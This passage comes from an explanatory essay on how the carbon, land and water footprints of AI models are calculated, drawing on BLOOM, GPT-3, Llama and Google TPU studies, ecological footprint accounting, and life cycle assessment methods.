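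A year later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that total emissions from training would fall within the decade if developers everywhere chose efficient models, chips, data centres and locations. Emissions from training the largest models have risen instead. According to the table in *Position*, training the biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 emitted 8,930 tonnes, 16 times as much as training GPT-3. The "five cars" figure is now low for training a large language model, although it was far too high for the search it described.

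### Average or marginal, yearly or hourly

A grid's average carbon intensity is the emissions of all its power stations divided by the electricity they generate. Its marginal intensity counts only the power stations that produce more when demand rises. Suppose a grid gets 80% of its electricity from wind and dams, with almost no emissions, and 20% from gas at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. The average is 100 grams, so the 1,200 kWh job has a footprint of 120 kg. But if the wind farms and dams are already producing all they can, gas has to supply the extra electricity, and the job adds 600 kg to the grid's emissions.

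Average intensity suits a yearly report, because all customers' shares add up to the grid's total emissions. Marginal intensity is more useful for deciding whether or where to run a job, but it is harder to estimate. Nobody can observe which power station responded to one job, and over several years higher demand may lead companies to build new wind farms or gas plants. The best-known footprints of AI models all use averages.

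This difference matters for the advice to train models where electricity is clean. Some reviewers of Patterson and colleagues' 2021 paper objected that moving a job to a clean data centre would only push other work into a dirtier one. Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres have spare capacity, and that demand for renewable energy funds more of it. Spare capacity doesn't prevent the extra emissions, because in the invented grid above, a job that moves into an empty clean data centre still makes the gas plants burn more. The second reply is stronger, but it holds only if the new wind farms would not have been built anyway.

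Carbon intensity also changes by the hour. A map by Patterson and colleagues shows that in 2020, Google's data centre in Chile ran largely on carbon-free power from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., but not at night. A yearly average is probably close enough for a training run that lasts for weeks, day and night, but it could be badly wrong for a job that takes three hours.

Guessing where a model was trained is even riskier. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates missing data for a large set of models and gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published figures of 50 to 80. The study attributes the gap to its assumptions about where the training took place and what electricity it used.

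### Local grid or purchased power

Companies report their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what the company emits itself, for example from a data centre's backup generators. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, including the manufacture of servers, and the use of its products. For a company that owns its data centres, the first part of the carbon formula is Scope 2 and the embodied share is Scope 3. For a customer who rents the servers, both are Scope 3. Cloud providers offer emissions dashboards, but Rojahn and Grum found that the methods differ between providers and that the dashboards often leave out Scope 3.

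The protocol has two methods for Scope 2. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while the market-based method uses that of the electricity the company has paid for. This can include electricity bought through a long-term contract with a wind farm, or claimed through certificates that each cover one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The renewable power goes into the grid and mixes with power from other sources.

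The location-based and market-based methods can give very different results for the same model. Luccioni and colleagues cite Meta's location-based figure of 11,390 tonnes for training its Llama 3 family. Meta's market-based figure is zero because it buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use.

Such purchases usually only have to match consumption over a whole year. Patterson and colleagues explain that, under the rules in force in 2021, a company could offset a megawatt-hour used in Georgia in July with clean power generated in Montana in November. Google had matched all its electricity use in this way since 2017. It also calculated a stricter figure, subtracting only clean power it had bought on the same local grid for the same hour, so a surplus in one hour didn't count towards the next.

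For Google's data centre in Iowa in 2020, the 1,200 kWh job would have had three different footprints:

| Method | Carbon intensity | Footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Local grid, no purchases | 478 g/kWh | 574 kg |
| Purchases matched by hour on the same grid | 80 g/kWh | 96 kg |
| Purchases matched by year | 0 g/kWh | 0 kg |

Supporters of the market-based method point out that long-term contracts help developers finance new wind and solar farms. Google had signed more than 50 such contracts by September 2019, and Patterson and colleagues credit them with over $7 billion of investment. Buying certificates from a dam that has operated for decades does not finance any new generation. The test, called additionality, is whether the reduction in emissions would have happened without the buyer's money. Rottenberg and colleagues mention criticism that market-based reports greatly understate the emissions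 of big technology companies' data centres.

In October 2025 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol published a draft revision of its Scope 2 rules for public comment. The draft would keep both methods but tighten them. A market-based claim would need clean power generated in the same hour as the electricity use, on a grid that could deliver it to the buyer, with exemptions for smaller companies. The location-based method would use the most detailed local and hourly data available. The organization planned to publish the final standard in 2027.

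Hourly matching would stop a company from covering its night-time use with solar power generated at noon. The main argument against it is that some companies may buy less clean power if matching every hour is too expensive. With or without hourly matching, the location-based figure is better for comparing AI models, since a developer's electricity contracts provide no information about its model.

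### Emissions from making the hardware

Analysts spread a server's embodied emissions over all the work it will do:

Embodied share = manufacturing emissions × hours used ÷ (lifetime in hours × utilization)

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) estimates that manufacturing emits 2,500 kg of CO2e per server and 150 kg per GPU. The computing centre that trained BLOOM replaces its servers after six years and has a utilization of 85%, meaning that the servers spend 85% of their lifetime working. This gives 6 × 8,760 × 0.85 = 44,676 working hours, so manufacturing adds about 56 grams of CO2e to each hour of work for the server and 3.4 grams for each GPU.

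At these rates, a server with eight GPUs has embodied emissions of 83 grams per hour. If the job in the running example ran on such a server at 5 kilowatts, it would take 200 hours to use 1,000 kWh, and its share of the embodied emissions would be about 17 kg. That would raise the total from 480 kg to 497 kg on the first grid, and from 60 kg to 77 kg on the second. If the server were busy only half as often, the job's share would double to 33 kg.

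The manufacturing figures are based on incomplete data. HPE, the maker of BLOOM's servers, had published a footprint only for a similar model, and Nvidia had published none for its GPUs, so the 150 kg figure is a third-party estimate of the minimum. The manufacturing total also leaves out network switches and cooling equipment, so the embodied share is probably too low.

BLOOM is an open language model built by BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers, on the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The final training run used 384 GPUs for 118 days. The team measured the system's power draw in three states to find out how much electricity went to things other than computation. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109.

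| Source of emissions | Electricity | CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the training | 433,196 kWh | 24.7 t | 49% |
| Idle servers and infrastructure | 256,646 kWh | 14.6 t | 29% |
| Making the hardware | – | 11.2 t | 22% |
| Total | 689,842 kWh | 50.5 t | 100% |

A footprint based only on the GPUs' electricity would have missed half of the total. Multiplying by the centre's PUE of 1.2 would have accounted for only part of the missing half, because idle servers count as computing equipment in PUE. The measured overhead was 59% of the running energy.

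However, the first two rows probably overlap. Luccioni and colleagues assumed that each GPU drew its full rated 400 watts during training, which already includes the power it draws when idle. In their test, the whole system drew 200 kilowatts. Over 118 days, that comes to about 568,000 kWh, or 32 tonnes for the two rows combined instead of 39. The total would then be nearer 44 tonnes, and overhead and hardware would still account for a large part of it.

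Embodied emissions make up a large share of BLOOM's footprint partly because French electricity is clean, at 57 grams per kilowatt-hour. At GPT-3's 429 grams, the same servers using the same amount of electricity would have produced about 296 tonnes of running and idle emissions, and the 11.2 tonnes for the hardware would have been less than 4% of the total. A high embodied share can therefore be a sign of clean power, and the percentage from one data centre doesn't apply to another.

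Chip makers know much more about manufacturing than outsiders do. Google's *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) used the company's own data to assess five types of TPU from raw materials to disposal. Luccioni and colleagues call it the most comprehensive analysis of AI hardware so far. The study found that electricity accounts for more than 70% of a TPU's lifetime emissions. It also introduced compute carbon intensity, which is a chip's lifetime emissions, including those from manufacture, divided by the number of operations it performs. The newer TPU v6e has a third of the compute carbon intensity of the TPU v4i.

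The TPU study uses a manufacturer's own records instead of guesses about manufacturing, which were the weakest part of the BLOOM estimate. But it covers chips that only Google makes, and the researchers were assessing their employer's products.

### Emissions from answering requests

The BLOOM team also measured the model in use. Over about 18 days on 16 GPUs in a Google data centre in the United States, it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh of electricity. Using a carbon intensity of 394 grams per kilowatt-hour, the team estimated emissions of about 340 kg, or 1.5 grams per request.

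Roughly three quarters of that electricity went into keeping the model in memory, which took about 0.28 kWh every ten minutes even when almost no requests arrived. Because the service received only 558 requests an hour on average, this fixed use added a lot to the emissions per request. A busier service would have lower emissions per request, so 1.5 grams is not a good estimate for a popular chatbot.

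### What drives training emissions

BLOOM is a single model. For *Counting Carbon*, Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia (2023) studied what makes carbon footprints differ across many models. They sampled 500 papers published between 2012 and 2021 and asked the first authors where they had trained their models, on what hardware and for how long. About 15% provided the details, giving the survey 95 models that classify images, detect objects, translate, answer questions or pick out names in text.

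Their formula was power × time × carbon intensity. The three factors varied by very different amounts:

- Power ratings ranged only from 180 to 300 watts per chip.
- Carbon intensity varied far more. The average was 512 grams per kilowatt-hour for the models that ran mainly on coal and 101 grams for those that ran on hydroelectricity. Coal, gas or oil was the main source for 73 of the 95 models.
- Training time ranged from 15 minutes to more than 400,000 chip-hours, with a median of 72.

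Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia conclude that the energy source and the training time affect emissions most, and the hardware's power much less. On the cleanest grid they found, the longest training run in their sample would have emitted about a thirtieth as much, though still more than a tonne.

The choice of chip still matters, because a better chip may have the same power rating but finish sooner, which this formula counts as a shorter training time. The TPUs in Google's architecture search drew slightly more power than the P100s that Strubell and colleagues had assumed, but did 3.3 times as much work per unit of energy. The survey also used power ratings instead of measurements, took yearly averages for carbon intensity and left out PUE, so its results could not show differences in how well the data centres ran their equipment.

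Models with higher emissions did not reliably perform better. More accurate models tended to emit more only in image classification, and even there the third-highest emitter was among the less accurate. Luccioni and Hernandez-Garcia found no clear link for translation. The survey ends in 2021, before the era of very large chatbots, so its average emissions are out of date, but the relationship between the three factors still holds.

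The grid strongly affects a model's carbon footprint, so a researcher who wants to compare models rather than locations has to assume the same grid for all of them. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's first models of that name, applies the American average of 385 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour to LLaMA, BLOOM and OPT, an earlier Meta model. The comparison is fair, but because every model's electricity use is multiplied by the same number, it compares only energy use, expressed in units of carbon.

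### From the final run to the whole project

A footprint for "training a model" usually covers only the last, successful run. The BigScience team also counted the electricity for everything else they did on Jean Zay, including trial models, evaluation and data processing. Running all of this, including the final BLOOM run, emitted 66.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The final run emitted 24.7 tonnes, or 37% of the total, which was less than the 35.8 tonnes from the trial models.

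Luccioni and colleagues estimate the whole project's emissions at 124 tonnes, including idle power and hardware, but this total seems to contain an error. They add 73.3 tonnes of idle and embodied emissions to the final model's 50.5 tonnes. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the project's 66.3 tonnes of running emissions instead gives about 140 tonnes.

In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI estimated the carbon footprint of a series of models with between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters. Making the hardware, developing the models and carrying out the final training runs emitted 493 tonnes in total. Development emitted about half as much as the final training.

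*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* misquotes this result, citing the OLMo team for the claim that extra runs can be at least half of the total footprint. The OLMo team's extra runs added half as much as the final training, which is a third of the two combined. The claim does fit BLOOM, whose trial models emitted 1.45 times as much as the final run, and it roughly fits OPT, whose developers estimated that experiments and other additional runs doubled its footprint.

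These ratios are far smaller than the 2,000-fold difference that Strubell and colleagues found in their own project. Their model was quick to train, so they could train it thousands of times. When one run takes a month on a thousand chips, developers have to experiment on smaller versions. For a large language model, multiplying the final run by 1.5 to 2.5 covers the three cases for which figures exist, but three cases are too few for a general rule.

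It isn't always clear that emissions from trial runs should count toward the final model's footprint. BigScience released some of its smaller models, and other people now use them. An analyst could reasonably give those models their own footprints instead of including all their emissions in BLOOM's, as long as nobody counts the same emissions twice.

For closed models, outsiders have to estimate emissions even for the final training run. Estimates for GPT-4 range from 3,088 tonnes, cited by Rottenberg and colleagues, to 18,870 tonnes, the top of the range in *Position*. The 2025 study that overestimated BLOOM's emissions puts GPT-4 at 15,000 tonnes and notes that this is close to a reference value of 12,000 to 15,000. But the reference value is also an estimate, so the agreement may only mean that both calculations share assumptions.

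## What does "ecological footprint" mean, and do AI papers use it in that sense?

A carbon footprint leaves out water, land and minerals, which belong to the third level of measurement. Verdecchia and colleagues call that level "ecological footprint" when classifying papers but "environmental footprint" when discussing the results. In environmental science, an ecological footprint is an area of productive land and water, while "environmental footprint" is a general term for many measures, from tonnes of greenhouse gas to cubic metres of water. The strict ecological footprint omits most of what AI researchers want to measure besides carbon.

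### Land as a unit of account

Rees introduced the ecological footprint in 1992, and he and Wackernagel developed it in their 1996 book *Our Ecological Footprint*. *Environmental footprints* (Fang, 2015) traces the idea to carrying capacity, the largest population that a given set of resources can support. Rees and Wackernagel instead asked how much productive land and water a given population needs.

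The Global Footprint Network, a research organization, later standardized the calculation. In the current version, Lo, Basnet and colleagues (2026), in *National Ecological Footprint and Biocapacity Accounts, Edition 2026*, add up six areas:

- cropland for food, fibre and animal feed
- grazing land for livestock
- fishing grounds
- forest that supplies timber and pulp
- built-up land under buildings and roads
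- forest that would have to grow to absorb the CO2 from burning fuel, minus the share that the oceans take up.

A country's footprint covers what its people consume, so it equals the footprint of production plus imports minus exports.

A hectare is 10,000 square metres, roughly a soccer field, but a hectare of good farmland produces far more than a hectare of dry pasture. The accounts therefore use global hectares (gha), which are hectares of world-average productivity. Lin, Hanscom and colleagues (2022), in *Guidebook to the National Ecological Footprint and Biocapacity Account Excel Workbook*, give the basic formula. Leaving out a correction for changes in yields over time, it is:

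Footprint = amount ÷ world-average yield × equivalence factor

The yield is the number of tonnes one hectare produces in a year. The equivalence factor converts a hectare of one type of land into global hectares (gha). It is 2.51 for cropland and 0.46 for grazing land, according to the Global Footprint Network's *Glossary*. Suppose the world average yield for wheat is 4 tonnes per hectare. Growing ten tonnes then takes 2.5 hectares of average cropland, and the footprint is 2.5 × 2.51 ≈ 6.3 gha. A farm with poor soil might need five hectares to grow the same amount, but the footprint would still be 6.3 gha.

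Local yields do affect biocapacity, which is the productive area a country has available:

Biocapacity = area × yield factor × equivalence factor

The yield factor is the country's yield divided by the world average. In a country whose farms produce twice the average, 100 hectares of cropland have a biocapacity of 100 × 2 × 2.51 = 502 gha.

The Earth had about 12.3 billion global hectares of biocapacity in 2026, or 1.5 global hectares per person. Global Footprint Network's *What the Ecological Footprint measures* puts humanity's demand at 1.8 Earths. This excess of demand over biocapacity, called overshoot, is the method's best-known result.

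### From 480 kilograms to 0.12 global hectares

The job in the running example had a carbon footprint of 480 kg on the more carbon-intensive grid. Converting this into an area requires a few published factors. The ones below are from the 2011 edition of the accounts, as reported by Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013) in *Does the Shoe Fit?*, a critique of the whole method.

1. The oceans absorb 28% of emissions, which leaves 480 × 0.72 = 346 kg of CO2.
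2. Carbon makes up 12/44 of the mass of CO2, so this contains 94 kg of carbon.
3. An average hectare of forest takes up 970 kg of carbon a year, so absorbing 94 kg within a year takes 0.097 hectares.
4. Forest is somewhat more productive than average land. Multiplying by an equivalence factor of about 1.24 gives 0.12 gha.

Blomqvist and colleagues combine these steps into a single factor of roughly 0.25 gha per tonne of CO2, which implies the 1.24. The job would occupy about 970 square metres of average forest for a year, which in global hectares is 8% of one person's share of the Earth's biocapacity. The calculation treats all 480 kg as CO2, although part of it would be methane and other gases, which the ecological footprint does not count.

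The factors have changed since 2011. Global Footprint Network's *National Footprint Accounts 2016 are out* (2016) announced a new carbon calculation that made the world's carbon component 16% larger, which would raise the job's footprint to about 0.14 gha. The 2026 edition reduced the carbon component because newer research found that the oceans absorb more CO2 than earlier estimates suggested.

On the cleaner grid, the same job emits 60 kg and has a footprint of 0.015 gha, each one eighth of the dirtier grid's 480 kg and 0.12 gha. The conversion multiplies every kilogram of CO2 by the same number, so it can't change which of two AI systems looks greener. Only the other five areas could do that, and they are usually tiny for a data centre.

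A hypothetical data centre that covers 50 hectares and draws 100 megawatts all year would emit about 350,000 tonnes of CO2, or 88,000 gha, if its electricity emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The accounts treat built-up land as former cropland, so with average yields the site itself would add 50 × 2.51 = 126 gha, about 0.1% of the total. Even at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the site would account for about 1%. The parts of the footprint other than carbon could become important if the electricity came from burning wood, because the accounts include the forest that supplies it, or from a dam with a large reservoir, because they count the reservoir as built-up land.

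### How much of the total is CO2

CO2 also dominates the footprint of humanity as a whole. These are the world averages per person for 2008, in global hectares, from Lin, Hanscom and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Footprint Accounting for Countries*:

| | Footprint | Biocapacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| Grazing land | 0.158 | 0.227 |
| Forest products | 0.279 | 0.776 |
| Fishing grounds | 0.090 | 0.162 |
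| Built-up land | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Forest to absorb CO2 | 1.715 | – |
| Total | 2.844 | 1.767 |

CO2 makes up 60% of the footprint. The accounts assign it no separate biocapacity because they already count the world's forests once. Without CO2, the footprint would be 1.129 gha and biocapacity would exceed it by 57%, so all of the overshoot comes from CO2.

None of the six areas represents minerals, toxic substances or the volume of fresh water people use. For a server, the accounts would include the CO2 from mining the metals and making the chips, but not the depletion of the ore, the chemicals that leak from the mine or the water that cools the data centre.

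The national accounts would give only a crude estimate of even the CO2 from making a server. According to Lin and colleagues, they multiply the weight of each traded product by the average energy it takes to make a tonne of that type of product. This may work for steel, but chips take a lot of energy to make for their weight, so an average for a broader group of products would probably be much too low. A study of a single data centre could avoid the problem by using manufacturers' data instead.

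### The dispute over the strict measure

People have criticized the ecological footprint for almost as long as it has existed. Venetoulis (2008) listed several complaints, including that the accounts set aside no space for other species and leave out the open oceans. In the same year, Fiala called the measure "bad economics and bad environmental science" in the title of a paper. Blomqvist and colleagues, from the Breakthrough Institute, the Nature Conservancy and two universities, considered it too misleading for any serious use in science or policy.

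One of their objections is that the rows for cropland, grazing land and built-up land cannot reveal damage. For cropland and built-up land, the method makes the world's footprint and biocapacity equal by definition. It also caps the footprint of grazing land at the amount available. The cropland row would balance even if farmers everywhere were wearing out their soil. The Global Footprint Network acknowledges in its glossary that the cropland calculation does not yet account for long-term soil degradation, which it attributes to a lack of consistent global data.

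Their other main objection is that the CO2 row depends heavily on how much carbon a hectare of forest absorbs. The accounts used 0.97 tonnes a year. At 2.6 tonnes, which many tree plantations exceed, the world's entire overshoot would disappear. The footprint of the 480 kg job would fall from 0.12 to 0.045 gha, although its emissions would be the same. Old-growth forests may absorb almost no carbon on balance, and using their rate would make the footprint approach infinity.

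Blomqvist and colleagues calculate that covering less than half the area of the United States with fast-growing eucalyptus would bring humanity's footprint down to one Earth. They use this example to argue that a government guided by footprint figures could end up with a policy that "no ecologist would recommend".

In *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth*, Rees and Wackernagel (2013) defended their method by arguing that the real rate can't be 2.6 tonnes, because then CO2 would not be building up in the atmosphere (quoted in Big Think's *Are Global Footprint Estimates Accurate?*). That is a good reason to prefer the lower number as a description of existing forests. But it doesn't explain why the accounts should convert emissions into existing forest instead of new plantations or the area of solar panels that would prevent the same emissions, and no measurement can settle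 that choice.

A better argument for using area is that land is limited and has competing uses. Trees planted to absorb carbon take up space that could produce food or timber, and a common unit shows this competition. Global Footprint Network's *Ecological Footprint Accounts Principles* (2020) adds that the carbon component would vanish if countries carried out the Paris climate agreement, while the other demands on land would remain. This is a reasonable case for using global hectares in national land planning, but a much weaker one for using them to compare two language models, whose footprints would consist almost entirely of converted CO2.

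The two sides also disagree about whether the equivalence factors contain value judgements. Global Footprint Network's *FAQ* says they do not, because they come from measurements of productivity. In a chapter written with Heijungs, Fang describes them as a weighting based on expert knowledge. The method supports Fang's description, because it combines measured data on land with scores and an assumption that people chose. It sorts the world's land into five classes and gives each a score, from 0.9 for "very suitable" to 0.1 for "not suitable". It then assumes that people grow crops on the best land, leave the next best under forest and graze animals on the rest.

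Global Footprint Network is more cautious about the accounts as a whole. Its *Ecological Footprint Accounting* (2020) describes the accounting as a constant choice between weak data, omissions and assumptions, all of which make the results less robust.

Blomqvist and colleagues ended the exchange with a short comment, *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013). They recommended stating greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of CO2e and developing separate, often local, indicators for damage to ecosystems. This advice seems right for AI, because an analyst needs the tonnes before calculating the hectares, and the conversion adds uncertainty about forests but no information about the AI system.

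### Footprint families

*Environmental footprint family to address local to planetary sustainability* (Vanham, Leip and colleagues, 2019) defines "environmental footprint" as an umbrella term for all the footprints researchers have developed since the 1990s. These include the ecological, carbon and water footprints, as well as footprints for land, materials, nitrogen, phosphorus, chemicals and several kinds of air pollution. Each covers one environmental concern in its own unit. A set of them used together is a "footprint family", and analysts can add or drop footprints to suit the question.

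The strict ecological footprint is therefore one of the larger group. Vanham's co-authors included Alessandro Galli of the Global Footprint Network, so even people who work on the measure accept that it needs to be used alongside others.

Fang chose a family of four:

| Footprint | What it adds up | Typical unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Productive land and water, including forest to absorb CO2 | Global hectares |
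| Energy | Forest to absorb CO2 from energy use | Global hectares |
| Carbon | Greenhouse gas emissions | Kilograms or tonnes of CO2e |
| Water | Fresh water, including water to dilute pollution | Cubic metres |

The energy footprint in this table is an area, whereas AI researchers who write "energy footprint" usually mean kilowatt-hours. According to Fang and Heijungs, the classical carbon footprint was also an area, the forest area from Wackernagel and Rees's 1996 book, and a version measured in CO2e replaced it in most research. Wiedmann and Minx broke with the older usage in 2008 when they decided to keep carbon footprints in tonnes.

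Researchers use footprint families because reducing one footprint can increase another, which measuring only one would not show. Fang and Heijungs cite a plant-based product whose carbon footprint was 27% smaller than the alternative's, but which required 93% more land, water and materials. Papers on footprint families are still rare. Vanham and colleagues counted 28 by the end of 2018, compared with 6,735 papers that mostly dealt with individual footprints.

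The footprints in a family overlap, so adding them up would count some harms twice. CO2 from fossil fuels appears in the carbon footprint as a mass and in the ecological footprint as the area of forest needed to absorb it. Nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that contains nitrogen, appears in both the carbon and the nitrogen footprint.

The same footprint can also represent very different amounts of harm. The usual material footprint adds up kilograms, so a kilogram of gravel counts as much as a kilogram of gold. Fang and Heijungs distinguish footprints that only add up amounts from those that weight each amount by its effect on the environment. Vanham and colleagues similarly distinguish pressures, such as the land a crop occupies, from impacts, which are the possible consequences. They assign impacts mainly to life cycle assessment.

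### What AI researchers mean by the term

For their third level, "ecological footprint", Verdecchia and colleagues cite a survey by Matuštík and Kočí (2021), *What is a footprint?* It starts with the ecological footprint but also covers carbon, water, land and material footprints, and footprint families. Matuštík and Kočí found no generally accepted definition of an environmental footprint and note that the original concept has drawn heavy criticism. Their survey is a sensible source for the broad meaning but an odd one for this level, because it includes the carbon footprint, which Verdecchia and colleagues treat as a separate level.

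The rest of the review also suggests the broad meaning. Verdecchia and colleagues describe the papers at this level as examining AI's "holistic impact" on nature. Their proposed definition of Green AI refers to "natural resources utilized" and doesn't mention land area or biocapacity. A paper could therefore belong to this level without measuring anything in global hectares, and the review's count of nine papers doesn't show how many, if any, used the strict measure.

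Other AI research also uses the broad meaning. Rojahn and Grum traced how definitions of Green AI widened beyond carbon to include water and the materials in hardware. The strict ecological footprint has no component for either, so "environmental footprint" is a more accurate name for the third level. Readers who find an "ecological footprint" in an AI paper should check its unit before comparing it with a figure in global hectares.

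The main criticism of the strict measure doesn't apply to this looser usage, because reporting litres of water and kilograms of copper requires no assumption about how fast forests grow. This kind of reporting also roughly matches Blomqvist and colleagues' recommendation to replace the single total with a set of indicators for identifiable resources.

Some of their other demands do apply to AI studies. They wanted indicators to include estimates of uncertainty and to fit the geographical scale of the problem, so a worldwide total of AI's water use would be of little use to them in assessing a shortage in one river basin. Their objection to combining unlike things would also apply to any study that merged carbon, water and minerals into one score. Whoever calculates such a score has to decide how many litres of water are as bad as a kilogram of CO2. Fang and Heijungs, who favour a single score,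 admit that such weights have always been controversial.

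## How are AI's demands on water, land and minerals calculated?

Researchers usually measure AI's use of water, land and minerals with a life cycle assessment (LCA), which gives a separate total for each kind of harm. *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues, 2021) found that analysts used LCA widely in other fields but had rarely applied it to AI. A few have done so since, including the French developer Mistral, which published an LCA of one of its own models.

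### The four stages

The standard ISO 14040 divides a life cycle assessment into four stages, and its companion ISO 14044 gives the detailed requirements. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply the stages to an AI model.

In the first stage, the analyst defines the goal, the functional unit and the system boundary. A developer might choose a family of trained models as the unit, while a customer would be more interested in a batch of answered queries.

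The second stage is the inventory, a list of everything one functional unit takes from nature or releases into it. Ligozat and colleagues describe a product's life as a network of "unit processes", such as making or running a server. Some flows connect two processes, as when a smelter sells copper to a factory, and others connect a process to nature, such as ore from the ground or smoke from a chimney. Analysts work out how much of each process the functional unit needs and add up only the flows to and from nature, so they don't count the copper again each time a company sells it.

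The third stage, impact assessment, converts the inventory into environmental impacts. In the fourth, interpretation, the analyst identifies the parts of the life cycle that contribute most to these impacts and checks whether gaps in the data or different assumptions would change the conclusions.

### From inventory to impacts

An inventory can contain hundreds of substances. To combine those that cause the same kind of harm, the analyst multiplies each amount by a characterisation factor:

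Impact = Σ amount × characterisation factor

If a process emits 100 kg of CO2 and 2 kg of methane, and methane's CO2e factor is 30, the process's climate impact is 100 × 1 + 2 × 30 = 160 kg of CO2e.

The European Union recommends the Environmental Footprint methods, a set of rules with 16 impact categories. The European Commission's *Life Cycle Assessment & the EF methods* lists them: climate change, ozone depletion, particulate matter, ionising radiation, smog, acidification, land use, water use, fossil resources, minerals and metals, toxicity to freshwater life, two categories for toxicity to humans (cancer and other diseases) and three for eutrophication. Eutrophication is the harm that excess nutrients do to soils, fresh water and the sea.

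These four categories show how different the units are:

| Category | Unit | What the factors reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | Cubic metres of deprived water | How scarce water is where the user takes it |
| Land use | Points | Effects on the soil's fertility, resistance to erosion, groundwater and ability to filter water |
| Minerals and metals | Kilograms of antimony equivalent | How scarce each material is |
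| Human toxicity, cancer | Comparative toxic units (CTUh) | Estimated additional cases of disease |

The land category measures effects on the soil, so a hectare of forest and a hectare of car park get different results. This differs from the ecological footprint, which measures area in global hectares. Land figures for AI are rare, although the UN University has published some.

A simple material footprint counts a kilogram of gravel the same as a kilogram of gold. The factors for minerals correct this by weighting each mineral by its scarcity, but the result depends on how scarcity is defined. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental Footprint (EF) Impact Assessment*, the 2013 method compared minerals with the "reserve base", roughly the deposits that people might one day mine. Later versions use the "ultimate reserve", which is everything in the Earth's crust. The same kilogram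 of copper can therefore have a different impact under the two versions. These factors cover only depletion, so if a copper mine poisons a river, the harm is counted under toxicity.

### Litres withdrawn and litres consumed

Water use can mean withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or consumption, which is the part that doesn't return to it, often because it evaporates. Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce IEA estimates that data centres withdrew about 5,500 billion litres in 2023 and consumed about 560 billion. Reporting withdrawal instead of consumption therefore makes the problem look about ten times as large. Studies of AI mostly estimate consumption, which is more closely connected to local shortages.

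AI consumes water in three places: at the data centre, at power stations and in chip factories.

Water = server energy × WUE + server energy × PUE × water per kWh of electricity + share of water for making hardware

The first part is the water used for cooling. Many data centres get rid of heat by evaporating water, and their water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres they use for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. The second part is the water that power stations evaporate while generating the data centre's electricity. It includes PUE because the building's overhead also uses electricity.

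The job in the running example used 1,200 kWh in the whole building at site A, including 1,000 kWh at the servers. Suppose the site has a WUE of 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, and generating each kilowatt-hour consumes 1.5 litres. Cooling then takes 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 litres and electricity takes 1,200 × 1.5 = 1,800 litres, for a total of 2,000 litres. If the operator reported only its WUE, readers could account for only a tenth of this water.

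*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) cites an estimate that running American data centres took 513 million cubic metres of water in 2018, about 75% of it for generating electricity. It also cites a finding that fewer than a third of data centre operators measure their water use effectiveness.

Estimates of the water used to train the same AI model can differ greatly depending on whether they include water used by power stations. Farid and colleagues repeat a widely quoted figure of 700,000 litres for training GPT-3, which seems to cover only cooling. *Position*, a 2026 paper, estimates 2.5 to 5.6 million litres when electricity generation is included. That range is wide even though the training run's energy use is known, because nobody outside the companies knows how much water each kilowatt-hour took. For Llama 3.1, for which the paper gives 8,930 tonnes of CO2e,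 it estimates 40 to 88 million litres.

Neither estimate for GPT-3 appears to include the water used to make the chips. An analyst would calculate it like embodied emissions, by dividing the water among all the hours the hardware will work. If making a server took 50,000 litres (an invented figure), the job's 200 hours out of 44,676 would add about 224 litres. The real amount is hard to find, and where the water comes from may matter more than how much is used. Farid and colleagues cite a forecast that at least 40% of existing chip factories are in places that will face high or extremely high water stress by 2030 and 2040.

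### Weighting water by scarcity

The European method multiplies each litre by a factor for the place it comes from. Suppose site A is in a dry region with a factor of 20, and the power stations that supply it are in a wetter region with a factor of 2. The 200 litres for cooling then count as 4,000, and the 1,800 litres for electricity count as 3,600. Cooling makes up more than half of the weighted total, although it is a tenth of the volume.

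The same effect appears in the United States. According to the studies that Farid and colleagues cite, the West and Southwest have roughly 20% of the country's servers but account for around 70% of the data centre industry's scarcity-weighted water use. Water consumed on site at data centres makes up about a quarter of the industry's national water use by volume, and more than 40% when weighted by scarcity.

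These weights can also create large differences out of almost identical measurements. Farid and colleagues built a system that sends AI requests to the data centre with the lowest weighted water use. They calculate the weight from a water stress score S, which runs from 0 to 5:

Weighted water = litres × (1 + 2 × S)

The researchers ran small language models on a task about health misinformation, then simulated what the same runs would have used at different sites. The weighted water per request varied 11.8-fold between data centres, from 0.098 to 1.155 millilitres. But the weight alone can vary by a factor of 11, so nearly all the spread comes from the formula. They chose the 2 in the formula themselves. With a 1 instead, the largest weight would be 6, and the spread would shrink by almost half.

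A scarcity-weighted water figure helps in deciding where to put a data centre, but it can't be compared with a meter reading, so it should be reported alongside the actual number of litres.

### Taking apart an A100

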